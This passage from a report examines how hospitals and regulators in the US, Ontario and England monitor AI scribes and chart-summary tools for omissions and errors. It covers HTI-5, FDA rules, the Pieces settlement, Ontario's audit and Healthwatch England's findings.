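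These figures count people, not drafts, so they can't give an error rate. They also cover every kind of AI, and people who had seen an error may have been more likely to answer. The 35% who were unsure may be the most informative figure, because many of these respondents work in safety and still couldn't say whether they had seen a wrong output. The question covered incorrect or misleading outputs but not incomplete ones, so it may also have missed some omissions.

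### Why voluntary reports undercount omissions

An omission is reported only if someone notices it, connects it with the AI tool and takes the trouble to report it, and a large share of cases is lost at each step.

Noticing a failure is hardest, for the reasons given earlier. Patients and relatives are often the first to detect other kinds of harm, but Joyce and colleagues point out that clinical AI is largely invisible to them. Reed would know that her doctor had recorded the visit, but probably not that the emergency doctor had read an AI summary.

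The cause of an obvious harm may still be unclear. If a patient reacts to a painkiller and the allergy list is empty, the doctor may report a medication error or assume that the patient never mentioned the allergy. A finished note looks the same whether a person or an AI scribe wrote the first draft. Duke's flag helps only if the person filling in the form suspects that AI played a part.

Doctors may not report the errors they find, because reporting takes time and can expose them to blame. A doctor who spots a missing allergy before signing can add it in five seconds and has little reason to spend five minutes reporting an error that harmed nobody. Yet these near misses would best reveal a pattern. If the doctor has already signed the note, reporting the AI scribe's omission also means admitting to having missed it.

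Suppose a hospital's clinicians sign 1,000 notes a month that each lack an important fact. If someone later notices 10% of the omissions, attributes half of those to the scribe, and reports one in five of these, the hospital receives only 10 reports. It would receive 20 if the number of omissions doubled, but also if the scribe stayed the same and a training session persuaded twice as many people to fill in the form. A department with many reports may therefore have a worse scribe or more conscientious staff.

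Reports are still worth collecting because they can reveal rare, serious failures that a random sample of 100 notes would almost certainly miss. A hospital can check each report against the source and search for similar cases, as in Reed's example. It can also compare the reports with its audits. If staff keep reporting a kind of omission that the auditors have never recorded, the auditors may be sampling the wrong visits or using too short a list of important facts.

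## What do regulators, accreditors and public auditors require?

As of December 2026, regulators in the United States, Ontario and England don't appear to limit how often an AI drafting tool may leave out something important. Several bodies ask hospitals to monitor these tools after launch, but mostly through guidance or voluntary schemes. At the end of December, the US government will stop requiring suppliers of health record software to tell hospitals how they tested certain AI tools.

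| Rule or body | Does it cover drafting tools? | Is it binding? | Does it require monitoring after launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US certification rules on predictive tools, until 28 December 2026 | Possibly chart summaries and some replies; probably not scribes | Only on suppliers that want certification | Suppliers must manage risks and disclose their monitoring plans |
| The same rules from 28 December | As before | As before | No |
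| US medical device rules | Mostly not | Yes, for devices | Makers must report serious harm; wider monitoring is under discussion |
| Joint Commission certification | Yes, along with a hospital's other AI | No | Yes |
| Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies | One company's hospital summaries | Yes, on that company | No |
| Ontario's list of approved scribes | Scribes only | Only on suppliers that want to be listed | Yearly security reports, but no checks of the notes |
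| NHS England's guidance | Scribes only | It is guidance, not law | It asks for ongoing audits |

HIPAA's audit-control rule binds US hospitals whatever tools they use, but it covers activity in the record, not whether a note is complete.

### What HTI-5 removes

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, describes the office's certification programme for record software as voluntary. But according to the National Law Review, hospitals and clinicians need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so nearly all of them have it. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians did, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

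Since January 2025, suppliers of certified software have had to disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about any predictive tool the software offers, such as an alert for possible sepsis. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the rule, lists some of them: who built and funded the tool, what data was used to train it, how well it performs, and how the supplier will maintain and monitor it. People often call this set of facts a model card. Suppliers have also had to manage the tools' risks. HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes both requirements from 28 December.

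ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but the final rule removed 14 and kept all the privacy and security criteria, including those for audit logs. However, suppliers will no longer have to submit plans for testing their certified software in real-world use, and they will report test results only for the interfaces that other programs use to read the record.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons for dropping model cards: clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. When ONC first proposed the change, it also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals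 health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

Suppliers of record software broadly welcomed the final rule. The EHR Association (2026), their trade group, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, though its statement didn't mention model cards.

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged. The Medical Group Management Association, which represents physicians' practices, argued that removing them would leave practices to assess suppliers' AI tools on their own and take on inappropriate risk.

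The two sides were partly talking about different readers. Some commenters pointed out that model cards were mainly useful to the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee AI tools. A sepsis alert's model card could be valuable to a committee that reads it once before buying, even if no doctor ever opens it. So ONC's point about clinicians, even if correct, doesn't show that the cards were useless.

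The change also moves work to hospitals and may not save them money. Legal 500 reports that ONC's analysis assumes suppliers will invest their savings in new technology instead of directly cutting prices.

### Did the removed rules cover drafting tools?

The removed rules probably never covered most ambient scribes, and it was unclear whether they covered other drafting tools. Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform*, a presentation from a health technology association, describes predictive decision support as software that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Its possible examples include documentation forms and "relevant data presentations". On a broad reading, the definition could cover a chart summary, since a language model learns from training data and the summary determines which facts a doctor sees.

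*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a guide to the earlier rule, defines the category more narrowly, as output about a particular patient that a clinician is expected to act on, such as a risk score or recommendation. It excludes tools that only help with workflow. A scribe that records what Anna Reed said about her knee would therefore be excluded, while a tool that drafted a reply advising her to stop taking naproxen might be included. A chart summary is harder to classify because it may recommend nothing and still change what the doctor prescribes.

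The requirements also applied only to predictive tools offered through certified software, so a hospital that bought a separate scribe from a company with no certified product would probably not have received a model card for it anyway.

Even a complete model card would have been of limited help with omissions. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the required facts included the tool's performance and monitoring, its intended uses, the uses it wasn't meant for, and descriptions of its training and test data. A committee could have learned from these that the supplier had tested a summary tool only on short charts, but it would still have had to audit its own drafts to find out how often the tool left out something important for its own patients.

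HTI-5 therefore removes less protection for drafting tools than for sepsis alerts. Hospitals mainly lose a standard list of questions that suppliers were used to answering. Nonalgorithmic recommends putting the 31 items into purchase contracts and requesting them again with every model update. For a drafting tool, a hospital could add the supplier's omission rate, its definition of an omission, the number of drafts it checked and the version of the tool that produced them.

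Nonalgorithmic argues that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum standard for AI tools that the FDA doesn't review. That rule concerns unequal treatment, so an AI scribe that omitted allergies equally often for every group of patients might not breach it.

ONC has started work on its next rule, HTI-6, and could propose it before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC said it might reconsider parts of AI oversight in that rule, but it hasn't committed to new disclosure requirements.

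### Why most scribes aren't medical devices in the US

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including administrative software. It also excludes certain software for keeping patient records, as long as the software isn't meant to interpret or analyse them for diagnosis or treatment. Some software that gives clinicians recommendations is excluded too, provided they can independently review the reasons for each one.

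A scribe that turns a conversation into a note for a doctor to check looks much like record-keeping software. Whether it counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, so new features can change its status. If Reed's scribe also suggested that her swollen knee might be infected, it would be doing more than keeping a record. Its maker would have to show that the exclusion for clinical recommendations applied, or treat the feature as a device. A chart summary that highlights a likely diagnosis is more likely to count as a device than one that lists past operations.

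Clinician review helps keep these tools outside the FDA's rules, because the law treats software that informs a professional differently from software that replaces one. This reasoning assumes that the tools inform the clinicians who review their drafts rather than replace them. Atiku calls that assumption the "drafting fiction", and the experiments described earlier give reason to doubt it.

### The FDA's ideas for monitoring generative AI

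On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The paper covers assessing a device's risk, testing it before sale and monitoring it afterwards, according to the FDA's press release. The agency asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*), so it imposes no duties.

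The FDA suggests judging risk on two scales. The first is how much the software does by itself, from giving information without directing any action to acting with no supervision. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A tool that drafts notes would probably rank low on the first scale because a doctor signs each note. It could still rank high on the second, since a note that omits an allergy can lead to a dangerous prescription.

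For monitoring after sale, the paper suggests three methods:

- rerunning standard tests at regular intervals
- having clinicians review a sample of outputs
- watching for a decline in performance

These closely match the fixed test cases, random samples and control charts described earlier. Current quality rules require a maker to verify a device again when its design changes. Lenz notes that generative AI can also drift without a distinct design change, so checks done only after updates could miss a problem.

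The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would suit drafting tools, whose faults partly depend on each hospital's patients and prompts. But Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, says the FDA has in practice been reluctant to make this trade and the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

Lenz also criticises the paper for not explaining how a maker should define acceptable performance when the output varies between runs. For a drafting tool, the maker would have to decide how many omissions of each severity are too many, and none of the proposed monitoring methods can be used to set that limit.

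Even if the FDA adopted every suggestion in the paper, the new requirements would apply only to medical devices, and most scribes are not medical devices. A hospital could still use these methods voluntarily. One of the paper's ideas for pre-launch testing is "shadow deployment", in which the tool runs on real cases but nobody uses its output. A hospital could run a new scribe this way for two weeks, with patients' permission, and compare its drafts with the recordings before any doctor relied on them.

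### Accreditation and voluntary certification

The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits US hospitals, and CHAI published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It applies to healthcare AI generally, including drafting tools, but hospitals don't have to follow it to keep their accreditation. Its seven parts cover governance; privacy and transparency; data security; ongoing quality monitoring; voluntary reporting of safety events; risk and bias; and training. The reporting part recommends that hospitals share safety events without identifying patients or staff, for example through a patient safety organisation such as ECRI's.

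In June 2026, the Joint Commission turned these ideas into a voluntary certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certification covers five areas, one of which is monitoring, evaluating and validating an AI tool's safety and performance. Hospitals and health systems can apply, and the Joint Commission assesses how they manage AI. It doesn't certify individual products.

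A certificate is therefore evidence that a hospital has a process for monitoring AI, not that its notes are complete. Suppose two certified hospitals use the same AI scribe. One compares 100 random drafts a month with their recordings, and the other tracks star ratings and the share of text that doctors edit. Both could call this monitoring, but the second hospital would miss most omissions. Certification would be better evidence about drafting tools if assessors asked to see the hospital's definition of an omission and the results of its last few audits.

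CHAI released governance playbooks the week before the certification launched. They cover eight subjects, including risk assessment and supplier management, and more than 100 healthcare organisations helped write them. Each hospital has to adapt them to its own circumstances. This is sensible given how much hospitals differ, but two hospitals could follow the same playbook and produce omission rates that can't be compared.

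### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

A state can act against misleading accuracy claims even if no regulator has reviewed the tool. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. At least four large Texas hospitals supplied the company with patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general's office announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that its figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

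The settlement lasts five years. If Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated or hire an independent auditor. It must also tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses of its products. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

The advertised rate would have been very hard to verify. If it meant one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations before they could be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. At the pace of the clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues, the review would take 57,000 hours. A hospital given such a claim should ask how many drafts people checked.

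The settlement binds only Pieces, and it doesn't require anyone to monitor the summaries. The disputed figure covered only hallucinations. A supplier could report an accurate hallucination rate for a tool that regularly leaves out allergies, so hospitals need to ask for the omission rate separately.

### What Ontario's auditor found

The most detailed public audit of how a government chose AI scribes is the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026). It examined how Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, had approved 20 suppliers. Doctors and other health professionals can buy scribes from these suppliers or from others.

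Supply Ontario had given every supplier the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals at two provincial health organisations had compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The auditor's staff read these evaluators' comments and didn't test the scribes themselves. The evaluators had found at least one kind of error in the notes from all 20 approved suppliers:

- 9 scribes invented information, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found".
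- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two visits, and 6 of these did so in both.

In the last result, eleven scribes missed mental health details in one note and six missed them in both, so 23 of the 40 notes (58%) had this kind of omission. That is higher than most of the omission rates reported earlier, but it comes from only two conversations, both of which included mental health problems, so it can't be used to predict how often the scribes omit something in ordinary visits.

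The test may also have been too easy on the suppliers. They produced the notes on their own premises and sent them in with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a supplier could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. Live demonstrations would have reduced that risk.

#### How much accuracy counted

The errors had little effect on which suppliers the province approved, because accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points available. The table shows some of the criteria.

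| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security | 63 | 45 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| All criteria | 530 | 405 |

A supplier needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any single criterion. One that scored zero for accuracy could still have earned 510 points, and one that also scored zero for security and for controls against bias could have earned 437. But a supplier with no presence in Ontario could have earned at most 371, so it would have needed full marks on everything else.

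The weighting is somewhat less lopsided than it looks, because suppliers first had to pass a qualifying stage that required, among other things, that the scribe produce comprehensive notes. However, suppliers only had to declare that they met the requirements. The agency relied on declarations for security too, and 11 of the 20 approved suppliers hadn't submitted an outside security audit or certificate.

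#### The government's reply

Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight in future, arguing that the qualifying stage and the scored criteria already gave them enough. But it agreed to set minimum scores, which may matter more. If a scribe must earn at least 15 of the 20 points for accuracy, for example, points for having a local office can't make up for a lower accuracy score.

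The agency also agreed to require evidence of bias testing and to consider live demonstrations. The auditor had recommended that scribes require doctors to confirm they have reviewed each note, and Supply Ontario said it would look into whether this was feasible. This would record who accepted the note, but it probably wouldn't catch many omissions, because a doctor who has forgotten that Reed mentioned aspirin could confirm the note in good faith without noticing that the aspirin is missing.

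Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said the errors occurred while the province was reviewing the scribes, not during use with patients, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true of the errors in the audit, but the province then approved the same suppliers, and the audit contains no later test showing that they had fixed the problems.

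Officials also said that they had received no reports of harm linked to the roughly 5,000 Ontario physicians who use scribes, according to a legal article on Mondaq. This is weak evidence of safety, since omissions often go unreported. Will Falk, a health policy researcher quoted in the article, argued that the industry had known for years that scribes from 2024 hallucinated and that every serious user assumes clinicians will check the notes. Falk is right that the results are old. The approved list took effect in April 2025, so the suppliers must have produced their test notes before then. Newer versions may do better, and repeating the test with new recordings would show whether they do.

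The auditor's five recommendations on scribes deal mainly with choosing suppliers and obtaining security reports every year. None includes measuring errors in notes once doctors are using the tools, so Ontario could adopt all five and still not notice if an update made an approved scribe worse.

### England's guidance and what patients noticed

England's guidance goes further by calling for hospitals to run the ongoing audits described earlier. NHS England also planned to publish templates for hazard logs and safety cases. A hazard log lists the ways a tool could harm patients and what the hospital is doing about each, and a safety case is the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. For example, a scribe's hazard log could list "allergy mentioned but missing from the note" as a hazard and a monthly check of visits that mention allergies as the safeguard.

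Clinicians remain responsible for each note. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026, instructs them to check the scribe's notes and letters before adding anything to the record.

It is less clear whether AI scribes used in England count as medical devices. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England issued guidance in April 2025 directing health services to use only scribes registered as Class I devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the MHRA has not classified AI scribes as medical devices and that nobody oversees them across England.

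This may be partly because Class I is the lowest-risk class, in which manufacturers generally declare for themselves that a product meets the rules. A supplier can therefore register its scribe even if the MHRA hasn't tested it or decided how to classify scribes in general. Registration isn't proof to a hospital that someone has independently checked the notes.

NHS England's list of suppliers works in a similar way. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) reports that in January 2026 NHS England published a registry of 19 suppliers that had certified themselves as meeting its core requirements. Stanciuc reports that 27 scribes were in use by the end of August. The difference doesn't prove that eight were unregistered, because more suppliers may have joined the registry since January and one supplier can sell several products.

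Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, began investigating after people complained to its local branches about mistakes in their records. For *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), it commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and collected 44 accounts from people who chose to respond. Several of these accounts described errors that the patient's health professional hadn't noticed. One patient, who also worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected.

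Stanciuc describes more of the errors that Healthwatch England collected. One summary left out a consultant's instruction to ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medicine. Another wrongly stated that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. In a third case, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", so the patient was told they had the condition. By the definitions used earlier, this is a commission error, even though a missing word caused it.

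These accounts can't show how common such errors are, because people with a bad experience may have been more likely to write in. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes. But the accounts show that patients can be useful auditors of visit notes, because they were in the room, they know their own history, and many can read the note online. The patient with migraine may also have remembered the appointment better than the consultant who signed the summary, who may have seen 20 other people that day.

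To play this part, patients need to know that a scribe was used, because otherwise they have less reason to check the note for the scribe's mistakes. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year said they weren't aware of a scribe being used, though many of their clinicians may not have been using one.

In the same poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the content. Healthwatch England wants regulators to agree on consistent guidance on how staff should check summaries and where patients can report problems, but it can only recommend this. A national commission on AI regulation was due to advise the MHRA by late summer, and the MHRA published guidance in August, according to Stanciuc.

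NHS England also says it is developing a consistent way to evaluate scribes across health and care settings. If that method includes a shared definition of an omission and requires notes to be compared with recordings, hospitals using any of the 27 scribes could compare their results. If it relies on time saved and user satisfaction, a scribe could score well even if its notes omit instructions such as the one about the migraine medicine.
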